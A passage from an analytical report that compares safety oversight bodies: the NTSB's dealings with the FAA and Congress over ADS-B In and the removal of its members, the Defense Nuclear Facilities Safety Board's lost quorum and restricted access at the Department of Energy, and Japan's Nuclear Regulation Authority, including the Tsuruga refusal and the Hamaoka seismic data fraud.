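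The FAA had to respond to the Board's recommendations but could refuse them, and some of its reasons have merit. To require equipment, it must normally publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and weigh the costs against the benefits. The Board can make a recommendation without doing any of this. The Eno Center for Transportation puts the cost of a receiver and display at about $1,500 to $3,000 per aircraft, which is probably more accurate for a light plane than for an airliner. Todd Inman, then a Board member, also questioned whether the technology was ready, according to FlightGlobal's *Firing of NTSB member Todd Inman comes amid battle in Washington*.

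The evidence on benefits is encouraging, but not all of it is strong. One study of flights from 2013 to 2017 found that aircraft with ADS-B In had a 53% lower accident rate and an 89% lower fatal accident rate. Owners who chose to pay for the equipment may have had newer aircraft or been more careful pilots, so the equipment may not explain the whole difference.

The NTSB (2026) simulated the Washington collision and found that an alerting system using ADS-B In would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and again at 35 seconds. The jet's existing collision-avoidance system worked as designed but could not give the pilots manoeuvring instructions at that low altitude. The helicopter was not transmitting ADS-B Out, though a different transponder was sending out information about it.

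The Ketchikan recommendation, which the FAA refused in 2023, covered commuter and charter operations. Flight 5342 was a scheduled airline service, so the jet could have lacked ADS-B In even if the FAA had complied in full. The FAA's earlier decision to write a general rule for ADS-B Out and leave ADS-B In voluntary mattered more to the collision than the 2023 refusal. After the collision, the FAA changed its position and said that it supports ADS-B In "and technologies like it".

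### Turning a recommendation into law

Congress can end this kind of argument by ordering the FAA to write a rule, specifying what the rule must require and setting a deadline. The FAA then no longer decides whether the benefit is worth the cost. Since the collision, the Senate and the House have each passed a bill that would do some of this.

The Senate's ROTOR Act, introduced by Senator Ted Cruz, would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft that fly where ADS-B Out is mandatory. For most private flights in aircraft under 12,500 pounds, the bill would allow cheaper options such as portable receivers, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026). The Senate passed the bill in December 2025. The Pentagon then withdrew its support, and the bill failed in the House by a single vote, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill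 announced by Cruz* (2026).

The House passed its own ALERT Act in April 2026, by 396 votes to 10. *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* (De Vries, 2026) describes Homendy's objections to the bill. It would have the FAA draft rules for "the best locator technology" instead of requiring ADS-B In outright, and exempt some business jets and small aircraft.

The Board lobbied openly over the ALERT Act. In February 2026 four of its members wrote to House committee leaders that they could not support the bill as introduced, and the Board gave congressional staff a side-by-side comparison of the bill and its own recommendations. The bill's looser wording would return the choice of equipment to the FAA, which had resisted requiring ADS-B In for years. The Board therefore had good reason to want the requirement in the statute itself, although a statute that names one technology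 may become outdated.

On 17 November 2026, negotiators from both chambers announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft that must have ADS-B Out. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported that the provisions on military aviation were still being negotiated. Senator Maria Cantwell wants military aircraft in shared airspace to meet the same standards as everyone else, according to KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. The Army's own inquiry, published in October, had added to the pressure for a bill by finding "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", as quoted in Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

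Neither bill had become law by the start of December 2026. Cruz hoped to pass the combined version by year's end, but Senator Jerry Moran, who chairs the Senate's aviation subcommittee, told an industry meeting that he would not be surprised if it slipped into 2027. The military provisions were still unsettled in December, when AVweb published *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. The Army had planned to restart helicopter training near the airport that month but postponed the flights after lawmakers and the Board objected. Neither the Board nor any individual lawmaker could order the delay, but the Army would have needed the FAA's approval to fly.

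### The President's power to dismiss Board members

By law, the President may remove a Board member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 5 May 2025 the Trump administration dismissed Alvin Brown, the Board's vice chair and a Democrat, whose term ran until the end of 2026. Experts could not remember a similar dismissal at the Board, according to the Associated Press' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026). The White House later said that it dismissed Brown because of his performance. Brown sued, arguing that the President had no lawful cause to remove him and had discriminated against him because he is Black.

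In March 2026 the administration also dismissed Inman, a Republican who had been the Board's spokesman at the scene of the Washington collision. The Los Angeles Times' *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (2026) reported allegations of drinking on the job, harassing staff and missing meetings. Inman denied them and called his removal "a political hit job". He had signed the letter against the ALERT Act eight days before his dismissal, but he had also expressed doubts about ADS-B In, so the timing is weak evidence that the administration removed him because of the dispute.

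On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that Congress may not restrict the President's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected members of independent agencies. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The commission exercises executive power by issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies.

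The Court did not rule on other agencies, except in a separate case that day, when it upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts accepted that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power". This seemed to leave open the possibility that the NTSB, which mainly gives advice, might keep its protection. Before the ruling, judges had raised that possibility for purely advisory agencies.

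But the Board does more than advise. It can issue subpoenas, and it hears appeals when the FAA acts against a pilot's certificate. On 31 October 2026 a federal district judge dismissed Brown's lawsuit. Moore (2026), in *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim*, on the conservative site RedState, reports that the judge concluded that firing Brown had violated the statute but that *Slaughter* applies to the Board. Hoff (2026), in *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal*, also reports that the judge relied on the June ruling.

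A district court's decision does not bind other courts, and a body that can only publish advice might still win a similar case. But under *Slaughter*, the more power Congress gives a safety body to compel others, the harder it is to protect the body's members from dismissal. Brown's case suggests that even a body that mostly makes recommendations may lose that protection if it has a few other powers.

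The dismissals have so far shown little sign of softening the Board's advice. The Board adopted its 50 recommendations, most of them critical of the administration's agencies, almost nine months after Brown's removal. Homendy's July 2026 statement came after Inman's removal and the Supreme Court's ruling.

Empty seats may be a more immediate problem. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, reported that Michael Graham's departure would leave the Board with three of its five members from 2 October 2026 unless a new member joined first. The Board needs three members for a quorum, so with only three in office, the President could end its quorum by dismissing one, and the Board would not regain it until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

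## United States: the nuclear weapons safety board and the Department of Energy

In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) faced the prospect of having just enough members to act. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (the Board) had already fallen below that minimum by October 2025. The Board advises the Secretary of Energy on safety at about 100 facilities where the Department of Energy builds and maintains nuclear weapons or handles the waste. The law sets out a far more elaborate procedure for replying to the Board's recommendations than to the NTSB's, but the Board had too few members to start it. In 2026 the department also reduced what the Board could see.

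### An adviser to a self-regulating operator

Congress created the Board in September 1988. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation by a department official, attributes the decision to growing concern about how well the department protected workers and the public. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (GAO, 2025), a review by Congress's audit office, adds that production had come before safety because of the urgency of building a nuclear deterrent. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened at commercial reactors, but they led lawmakers to doubt that the department could keep its own plants safe without an outside check.

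Section 2286a of title 42 of the U.S. Code requires the Board to advise the Secretary "in the role of the Secretary as operator and regulator" of these plants. The law states this dual role as a fact, while India's Kakodkar committee criticized the Railway Board for having it. In 1997 Congress ordered the Board to compare its work with regulation by an outside agency, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the law still names the Secretary as regulator.

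The Board reviews the department's safety standards, investigates dangerous events and practices, and can subpoena witnesses and evidence. It has about 110 staff, including resident inspectors at five of the ten sites. It must also review the design of each new plant before construction begins, but under the statute nothing the Board does or fails to do in that review may delay or prevent construction. The Board therefore lacks the power over new plants that an Indian railway Commissioner has over new lines.

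Before recommending a measure, the Board must consider whether the measure is technically and economically feasible and, if it has enough data, assess the risk. The NTSB need not do this, so the Secretary of Energy has less reason than the FAA to complain that safety recommendations ignore cost.

### The reply procedure, date by date

Suppose the Board sends the Secretary a draft recommendation on 4 January 2027, and the Secretary at first rejects part of it. The calendar below shows roughly what would follow under U.S. Code section 2286d. The statute sets no fixed number of days for the Board to publish its recommendation or to answer a refusal, so those two dates are assumptions. The calendar also assumes that the Secretary's decisions are published on the day they are made.

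| Date | Step | Limit in the statute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The Board sends a draft with its supporting analysis | At least 30 days before the final version |
| 3 February | Last day for the Secretary's comments | 30 days from receipt, or longer if the Board agrees |
| 4 February | The Board sends the final recommendation | Any time after the comment period |
| 11 February | The Board publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal | "Promptly" |
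| 13 March | Last day for public comments | 30 days from publication |
| 28 March | The Secretary accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part, and publishes the response | 45 days from publication, plus up to 45 more (12 May) if the Board agrees |
| 27 April | Last day for public comments on the response | 30 days from its publication |
| 10 May | The Board reaffirms or revises the recommendation | None |
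| 9 June | The Secretary makes a final decision, publishes it with reasons and reports to Congress | 30 days from the Board's notice for the decision |
| 7 September | The Secretary sends the Board a plan for whatever he has accepted | 90 days from publication of the decision, plus 45 more (22 October) if he gives Congress his reasons |
| 7 September 2028 | The Secretary completes the plan | One year from sending it, or a report to Congress with reasons and a completion date |

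If the Secretary accepts everything in the first reply, there is no second round, and the department counts the 90 days from the published response. A Secretary who wants to refuse must do so twice, the second time publishing reasons and reporting to six congressional committees. The FAA has to do less, because a single letter satisfies its duty to the NTSB. But if the Secretary still refuses after the second round, the procedure ends.

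Congress added the draft stage for the board's recommendations in 2013. It lets the department correct mistakes before a recommendation becomes final, which is useful when the recommendation concerns a plutonium plant that the department's engineers know best. It also gives the department at least a month to argue for weaker wording before the public sees the final text.

The Secretary can also decide not to carry out a recommendation he has accepted, so production can still take priority over safety. To do so, he must report in writing to the President and Congress that carrying it out is impracticable for budgetary reasons or would affect the department's ability to meet the year's requirements for the weapons stockpile.

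If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it sends its recommendation to the Secretary of Energy and the President at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Energy gives his view to the President, who decides and must then promptly give Congress his reasons. This takes the decision away from the operator, but the statute sets no deadline in days for any of these steps, even though these are the most dangerous cases.

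### One rejection and one unfinished acceptance

The department rejected the Board's Recommendation 2019-2, which concerned plants that handle tritium at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The Board feared that a serious accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could expose nearby workers to large doses of radiation. In October 2023 it asked the department for a yearly report and briefing on safety improvements there.

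The department delivered both in May 2025. By then it had adopted a new safety analysis for the tritium plants, which added controls against fires, lifting accidents and vehicle impacts. The rejected recommendation may have encouraged these changes, but the department does not credit it. The department missed the 4 April 2026 deadline for the following year's report. After the rejection, the Board had no implementation plan to enforce and had to rely on asking for updates.

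In February 2020 the Board advised in Recommendation 2020-1 that the department's nuclear safety regulations, directives and standards lacked the requirements needed to protect workers and the public adequately. The Department of Energy (2026) says in its annual report to Congress on its dealings with the Board that it accepted this recommendation. By October 2024 the department had completed 11 of the 17 milestones in its implementation plan, and the DNFSB (2025) listed the remaining six in a letter to the Secretary.

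| What the department still owed in October 2025 | Due date |
|---|---|
| A new order on the safety documents that govern how each plant operates | 27 December 2024, later 31 March 2025 |
| A revised standard for reviewing and approving those documents | 27 December 2024, later 30 June 2025 |
| A revised standard for classifying plants by hazard | 8 June 2025 |
| A proposed regulation incorporating the hazard standard | 1 September 2025 |
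| A notice on the use of older versions of the hazard standard at less hazardous plants | 1 September 2025 |
| A technical paper on options for regulation | One year after the new order |

The new order matters most. It would replace ambiguous requirements with firm ones, and experts from industry, the department and the Board had helped to draft it. In May 2025 the department told the Board that it could not estimate when it would finish the order or the two standards. According to its annual report, it has paused all work on standards and directives to comply with executive orders.

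As of July 2026 the department had still not delivered the outstanding work. When a plan takes more than a year to complete, the statute requires the Secretary to tell Congress why and when he will complete it. The department submitted its May 2026 report partly to meet this requirement, but the report gives a reason for the delay on Recommendation 2020-1 and no completion date. An indefinite pause is hard to distinguish from a refusal, though the Secretary would have had to defend a refusal in public.

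The department took until January 2024 to carry out a 2019 recommendation on hazards at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where it assembles and dismantles warheads, and the Board closed that recommendation a year later. But the pause also affects the Board's most recent recommendation, from January 2024, on moving radioactive material within the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. The Board had found that the laboratory was not analysing some possible accidents, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff.

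### Limits on what the Board can see

In 2018 the department issued an order limiting the Board's access to its sites and information. Congress responded in December 2019 by rewriting section 2286c to replace the Board's "ready access" to facilities, staff and information with "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of the hazard category the Secretary has assigned to a facility. The Secretary may withhold information only from a person who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the information for their duties. The Secretary must notify the Board in writing when denying a written request, and both sides must report such denials to Congress every six months.

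The department reissued its order in June 2020, but the two agencies still interpreted it differently. In 2022, at Congress's direction, they signed a memorandum on access. The Board says the department cooperated fully for most of the past three decades.

The first of the Board's two 2026 reports to Congress was fairly mild. Lee (2026), the Board's only remaining member, wrote in January that the Secretary had not formally denied any request in the second half of 2025. But several replies were late, and one delay had already made a review less useful. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the department's weapons programme, was considering whether to exempt an underground laboratory in Nevada from requirements on fire suppression and the safety of people inside. Its own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable.

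The Board's staff tried for five months to discuss the plan with the NNSA, without success. In the meantime the agency's leaders conditionally approved the exemption before the Board could give any advice, so they did not have to reject any.

By July the tone had changed. The DNFSB (2026) told Congress that its access problems were the most significant in its history. The department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months, some of them for meetings and reports that the Board's staff had long received. Several denials followed a memorandum that senior department officials had issued on 10 March. The NNSA gave reasons such as these:

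- It closed its regular safety call with its sites to the Board because the call was only for its own personnel and contractors.
- It stopped sending a weekly report from the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee because the report contained "deliberative or pre-decisional" information.
- It withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex because they were "intended strictly for internal purposes".
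- It withheld a schedule of nuclear experiments in Nevada because the document went beyond the Board's mission.

Most of these reasons fit badly with the statute. Section 2286c has no exception for internal or pre-decisional documents. It also forbids the Board to publish deliberative information obtained from the department, which would make little sense if the department could keep that information from the Board. The argument about the Board's mission is better, since the Secretary may withhold information that a person does not need for their duties. But plans for hazardous nuclear work at a site the Board oversees seem central to those duties.

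The NNSA has a more serious legal argument about Pantex. The Board was reviewing the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives, because a stray current could be dangerous. In March 2026 the NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction. The statute excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the Board's functions, but gives it access to any information about weapons that it needs for its work on the plants, and the testers are part of the plant's own safety programme. By July the NNSA had not announced a conclusion, and the Board could not do the review.

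These restrictions came while the department was revising its nuclear safety rules and increasing production. By December 2025, the Board had asked for any draft changes to the regulation that protects workers from radiation, and it was still waiting in July. It had also asked for a memorandum on removing the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" from the department's rules. Advice on a new rule is most useful before the department adopts it, so a long delay in answering these requests may do as much harm as a refusal.

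The Board wrote to the Secretary on 29 April and asked for a plan to resolve the problems by 30 May. He did not reply. The Board could use its subpoena power next, but in its July letter it relied on informing Congress. In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) brought wider attention to the Nevada restrictions, which included the loss of access to unredacted reports, schedules of hazardous work and operational databases.

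### The department's case

According to the department's annual report, in the year to September 2025 it answered 181 requests from the Board with more than 3,000 documents, took part in 12 meetings or briefings, and completed its responses to 13 of the Board's reporting requirements. The Secretary also met the Board that September. These figures are good evidence that the department was not ignoring the Board at that time, but they predate the denials of 2026.

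The Department of Energy also sometimes disagrees with the substance of the Board's advice. In June 2025 the Board raised concerns about ageing hoists at the department's underground waste repository in New Mexico, which miners would need in order to escape. The department agreed that the hoists might be unreliable but disputed that this made them unsafe. It nevertheless repaired one shaft and planned further repairs and new hoists. An advisory arrangement should work this way, with the operator explaining why it disagrees and the Board able to judge what the operator does.

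The department could also argue that the Board duplicates existing oversight. The department's contractors, field offices, headquarters programmes and a separate assessment office all check safety. Preparing documents for the Board takes staff time, and in 2025 the department paused a joint workshop on ageing equipment while it considered the costs and benefits. The objection about staff time has some merit for workshops and repeated briefings. But all of the department's own checks operate under the Secretary's authority. At the Nevada laboratory, the NNSA's experts did their job and their leaders approved the exemption anyway, so another layer of internal review would probably not have helped.

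The Board has not always been a good adviser. According to GAO, outside assessors in 2018 attributed the Board's low morale and declining effectiveness to divisions among its members. The Board has since carried out 36 of the 41 management reforms that outside reviewers recommended, and staff satisfaction has risen from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 in 2024. The earlier dysfunction might explain why officials were reluctant to deal with the Board in 2018, but it is a weaker reason to restrict its access in 2026.

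### A board with one member

The Board has five seats, which have not all been filled since 2017. It needs three members for a quorum and first lost its quorum in October 2023. According to Weapons Complex Monitor's *Senate votes to confirm Lee to DNFSB* (2024), the Senate confirmed Patricia Lee by 54 votes to 41, a year after her nomination. Her arrival in July 2024 restored the quorum, but the Board lost it again in January 2025 when its chair's term ended. Thomas Summers, the acting chair, left in October 2025. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that Lee was then the only member and the new acting chair.

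The 2019 law that strengthened the Board's access also made such a collapse more likely. Before then, members could stay after their terms ended until a successor took office. Now they may stay only if their departure would leave the Board without a quorum. Board officials told GAO that Congress wanted to remove members who were not working well together. The exception could not keep Summers in office, because the Board had already lost its quorum by October 2025.

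When the Board lacks a quorum, U.S. Code section 2286 lets the chair exercise its powers for up to a year. The chair must notify Congress that the quorum has been lost, then wait 30 days before making any recommendation. The chair also needs another member's agreement to make a recommendation or open an investigation, and after Summers left, Lee had no other member to ask. The year ended in January 2026, so adding a second member would no longer be enough to let the chair use these powers.

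GAO describes what remains as essentially "non-binding advice". The Board's formal recommendations were never binding either, but each one required the Secretary to respond by a deadline and defend any refusal in public. A letter from a lone member does not trigger these requirements. The Board can still ask the department for reports and briefings because Summers delegated that power before he left. The department missed several of the deadlines for these in 2026.

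It is less clear whether Lee can hold hearings. Officials told GAO that the Board cannot hold them without a quorum, but the statute says that fewer than three members may hold them. The chair or a member the chair has designated must sign subpoenas, and Lee signs her letters to Congress only as "Board Member". A challenge to a subpoena could therefore become an argument about her authority before a court considered the department's reasons for withholding the information.

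Department officials told GAO that the state of the Board does not affect their daily dealings with it. Board officials feared that the department would take the Board's letters less seriously if they did not come from a full panel of experts. The department's growing number of missed replies in 2026 is consistent with that fear, but new leadership and new policies could also explain it.

The President must nominate a replacement within 180 days of a term's end or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee, then report again every 90 days until he nominates someone. The statute sets no penalty for failing to do so. Exchange Monitor's *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog's future* (October 2025) reported that the White House had made no nominations, though Summers understood that it was vetting two people. In July 2026, Lee's was still the only name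 on the Board's letterhead. Her term ends in October 2027, and she cannot serve a second. A President can thus disable the Board by leaving its seats empty, without resorting to dismissal, which the President used at the NTSB.

The Board's staff continue to inspect and publish. On 28 October 2026 radioactive material caught fire inside a sealed work box at Savannah River and burned for 45 minutes. The Board released a one-page report within about five weeks. La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab* describes the report's findings. The extinguisher failed to put out the fire, and some emergency responders had trouble getting through security because of their badges. Workers had also been handling "orders of magnitude greater quantities" of the material than before. With only one member, the Board cannot turn such findings into a formal recommendation that the Secretary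 would have to answer.

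## Japan: from an advisory nuclear commission to a binding regulator

Japan's economy ministry once made nuclear safety decisions with advice from outside experts on the Nuclear Safety Commission, much as the U.S. Department of Energy still decides with outside advice. The Commission reviewed licence applications for commercial reactors but could not refuse them. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, parliament abolished the Commission and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which can keep a reactor shut. In 2024, the NRA refused a company permission to restart a reactor for the first time. Soon afterwards, it learned that another company had been giving it manipulated earthquake data for years.

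### Two reviews and one decision

The government set up the Commission in 1978, after a radiation leak on the nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu* damaged public confidence. The Prime Minister appointed its five members with the consent of both houses of parliament. Private companies owned the reactors. The economy ministry promoted nuclear power, and from 2001 one of its branches, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), handled licensing and inspection.

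When a company applied to build a reactor, NISA reviewed the design first. The minister then had to hear the Commission's opinion on whether the company was competent and the design safe. Officials called this second review a "double check". After the minister granted the licence, the ministry was again responsible for approving the detailed design and inspecting the plant.

Earlier versions of the reactor law required ministers to respect the Commission's opinion as well as hear it, but neither the earlier nor the later wording obliged them to follow it. The Commission could also send a formal recommendation to a minister through the Prime Minister. It first did so in 2002, after Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) admitted falsifying inspection records.

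The courts gave expert opinions of this kind some legal weight. In a 1992 case about the Ikata reactor, the Supreme Court held that a licence is unlawful if the government relied on an expert review that used unreasonable standards or contained serious errors. Residents near a plant could therefore challenge a licence in court by showing that the review behind it was flawed, but the Commission still had no power over the minister.

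Japanese administrative law separates two kinds of expert body, named after the articles of the National Government Organization Act that describe them. An "Article 8" council deliberates and advises, and a minister decides. An "Article 3" commission exercises executive power in its own name, so it can issue rules, grant or refuse permits and give orders. The Commission was an advisory body, although it sat in the Cabinet Office under a separate statute.

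| | Nuclear Safety Commission, 1978–2012 | Nuclear Regulation Authority, since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal type | Advisory council | Commission with executive powers |
| Members | Five, appointed with parliament's consent | Five, appointed with parliament's consent |
| Role in a licence | Gives the minister an opinion | Grants or refuses it |
| Role after the licence | Comments on the ministry's oversight | Inspects, and can order a reactor to stop |
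| Location | Cabinet Office | Attached to the Environment Ministry |

The 2012 reform changed the members' powers far more than the way they were appointed, which was much the same for both bodies.

### What the parliamentary investigators found

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. Parliament set up an independent investigation chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. The investigators interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. They called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. They believed the companies had captured their regulators, partly because the companies knew more about the technology.

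In some of the failures they described, NISA had authority and did not use it. Since 2006, NISA and TEPCO had both known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power there. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it, but gave no specific instructions. In 2008 TEPCO staff calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, well above the ground around the reactors. The company told NISA about this figure four days before the disaster.

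NISA also knew of measures that the American regulator had required after the attacks of September 2001 to help plants cope with the loss of large areas and the equipment in them, but it didn't share them with the Japanese companies. The investigators thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had shared them and TEPCO had acted on them.

The Commission sometimes pushed for stricter rules. In 2006 it began to revise its guide on emergency planning to match international standards, which called for plans for immediate evacuation of the area nearest a plant. NISA objected that this would alarm the public, and its director told the commissioners not to "wake a sleeping child". The Commission largely gave way, even though it was responsible for writing the guide. A stronger legal position might have helped it resist.

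The Commission's own judgement was poor in its guidance on power loss. Its 1990 design guide said that reviewers need not consider a long loss of all alternating current, because workers could be expected to repair the power lines or the emergency generators. In practice, reviewers accepted plants that could cope for about 30 minutes. The worst-hit reactors at Fukushima had no alternating current for more than a week.

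The Commission had a chance to correct this in the early 1990s, when it set up a working group on station blackout, the total loss of alternating current at a plant. According to the parliamentary investigators, the Commission told the companies they did not need to consider station blackout, then asked them to write the justification. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Commission in 2011, admitted to the investigators that its guides were defective.

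If the Commission's advice had been binding in 1990, the ministry would have had to apply this guide, and the plants would have been no better prepared. Binding power would have mattered more for the tsunami risk, if someone had been willing to use it. NISA had more power than the Commission and still did nothing, although the law gave it no clear basis for making existing plants meet new standards.

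Even an order might not have prevented the disaster. In June 2022 the Supreme Court held, by three votes to one, that the state did not owe damages to evacuees. The majority reasoned that a sea wall built to the forecasts of the time would probably not have stopped the much larger tsunami that came. The dissenting judge thought that the minister should have acted and that a proper response would have included watertight buildings. The dissent seems to me closer to what a cautious engineer would do with an uncertain forecast, but the case shows how hard it is to prove that the lack of an order caused a disaster.

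### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened in September 2012. Its chair and four commissioners serve five-year terms, and the Prime Minister can remove them only on grounds listed in the law. People who work for nuclear companies cannot be commissioners. Article 24 of the NRA's founding Act also requires it to report to parliament each year, according to its *令和７年度 年次報告*, the report for the year to March 2026.

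New safety standards took effect in July 2013 and applied to existing reactors as well as new ones. To restart a reactor, a company needs the NRA to approve the basic design, then the detailed design and construction work, then the operating rules. Inspections follow. The company also seeks the local governor's consent. The reactor law does not require this consent, but it has become a second veto in practice. Niigata's governor accepted the restart of TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in November 2025, and unit 6 started up two months later, according to Nippon.com's chronology *原子力発電所マップ2026* (2026).

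The NRA has also used its powers against running plants, in ways the old Commission could not have. In 2020 Kyushu Electric had to stop a reactor at Sendai because it had missed a deadline for building anti-terrorism facilities. In April 2021 the NRA forbade TEPCO to move fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa after finding serious security lapses, and kept the ban in place until December 2023.

### The refusal of Tsuruga unit 2

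Japan Atomic Power, owned mainly by the large utilities, applied in 2015 to restart unit 2 at Tsuruga, on the Sea of Japan coast. The standards forbid safety-critical buildings over a fault that may have moved in roughly the last 120,000 years. A fault known as K runs a few hundred metres from the reactor building. The NRA's reviewers had to decide whether K might still be active and whether it might extend under the reactor.

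In 2020 the reviewers found that the company had rewritten its descriptions of rock samples from boreholes without telling the reviewers. S&P Global (2024) reported that problems with the documents led to a two-year suspension of the review. On 26 July 2024 the NRA's staff concluded that the company could not rule out an active fault beneath the building, so the reactor did not meet the standards. Five days later the commissioners summoned the company's president, who wanted to revise the application.

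He asked for time to do more surveys. The commissioners turned him down, invited public comment on a draft refusal, and made the refusal final on 13 November 2024. It was the NRA's first refusal under the new standards.

Neither side had proved whether the fault was active, and under the NRA's rules the applicant loses in that case. Before 2011, when the risk of a tsunami was similarly uncertain, the Fukushima reactors kept running while TEPCO studied the question. The NRA's rule can seem unfair to an operator, because it is hard to prove that a fault has not moved in 120,000 years, and the NRA may sometimes keep a safe reactor shut. Accepting these drawbacks is reasonable when a building sits directly above a possible active fault.

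After the refusal, Japan Atomic Power said it would do more surveys and apply again, which the law allows. Delay costs this company less than most, because the utilities that used to buy its electricity have kept paying it basic charges while its reactors stand idle.

### The Hamaoka earthquake data

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant stands about 200 km west of Tokyo, in the area expected to rupture in a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough. The company shut down its reactors in May 2011 at the government's request. It applied to restart unit 4 in February 2014 and unit 3 in June 2015. The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) reports that in September 2023 the NRA broadly approved the plant's "design basis ground motion", the strongest shaking the plant must withstand.

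The company had told the NRA that it simulated the shaking 20 times under different conditions and used the result closest to the average. Employees instead picked the result they wanted and then selected 19 others to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Suppose 20 unselected runs would average 1,000 units of shaking and the company would prefer 850. It can run the simulation many more times, keep a result of 850, and submit it with 19 others that average about 850. A reviewer who sees only those 20 results has no reason to object.

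A whistleblower contacted the NRA in February 2025, and its staff began interviewing Chubu in May. The company admitted the fabrication in mid-December, according to AP (2026), and disclosed it publicly on 5 January 2026. The NRA halted the review and announced two days later that it was scrapping the review altogether. On 26 January, the NRA began inspecting the company's headquarters in Nagoya. The Star's *Japan's nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator's HQ over data fraud* (2026) reported that the regulator would examine records and interview the employees involved.

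By then Chubu had had months to alter its records. Since the interviews began, it had gathered data after the fact or overwritten existing data in 69 of the 225 cases under investigation, according to Jiji Press' *中部電、不正隠しか*. The NRA's chair, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said he suspected a cover-up. The NRA had the power to enter the company's offices, and an earlier inspection might have preserved some of the original data.

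In September, outside lawyers the company had appointed reported improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments. Staff had felt under pressure from senior managers over the delays to the restart, and managers had dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The company's president and chairman resigned.

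Chubu withdrew both applications on 25 September, so the NRA could no longer reject them. The NRA told reporters that no company had withdrawn an application over misconduct before, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications*. The economy ministry, which regulates electricity businesses and still promotes nuclear power, ordered the company to reform. It issued the order on 6 November and required a plan to prevent a recurrence, according to The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations*. Chubu submitted the plan on 26 November and announced penalties for 13 people, two of whom it asked to resign, according to CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*.

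The fraud also led to the dismissal of a lawsuit that 31 people had filed in 2011 to stop the reactors from operating. On 27 October 2026 the Shizuoka District Court said that Chubu had in effect swindled the NRA out of its favourable assessment. It then dismissed the case without ruling on the plant's safety, because the reactors had no realistic prospect of restarting, as reported in Jiji Press' *浜岡差し止め、訴えを却下*. The residents' lawyer said they would appeal.

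### Checking the operators' figures

The NRA did not discover the fraud itself, and its critics want it to start running its own calculations as cross-checks. Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of parliament, raised this with Yamanaka on 24 November, citing the lawyers' report, which said that cross-checks by the NRA would have prevented some of the misconduct. *規制委が独自解析を* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata, reports that Yamanaka replied that the NRA was considering making companies keep important data traceable, but would not do cross-checks.

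One of the commissioners had already told the nuclear industry's own safety institute why he was reluctant. In *JANSI Annual Conference 2026 挨拶*, Sugiyama (2026) gave his personal view that reviews cannot realistically assume false information. He argued that the main difficulty is trust rather than cost or technique. A review depends on each side trusting the other's competence and honesty, and it becomes hard to conduct once the regulator has to consider possible lies. He accepted that the NRA would have to do something, as long as it was practical and effective.

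This argument has some merit, because engineers on both sides have to discuss uncertain models frankly, and a company that expects to be treated as a suspect may volunteer less. But the NRA could routinely rerun a few important calculations for every applicant without accusing anyone. The pre-2011 regulator had a technical support body that ran cross-check analyses of safety calculations, and the NRA absorbed that body in 2014. Traceable data would help an inspector who already suspects something, but it would do less to reveal a selection that the company made before it began keeping records for the NRA.

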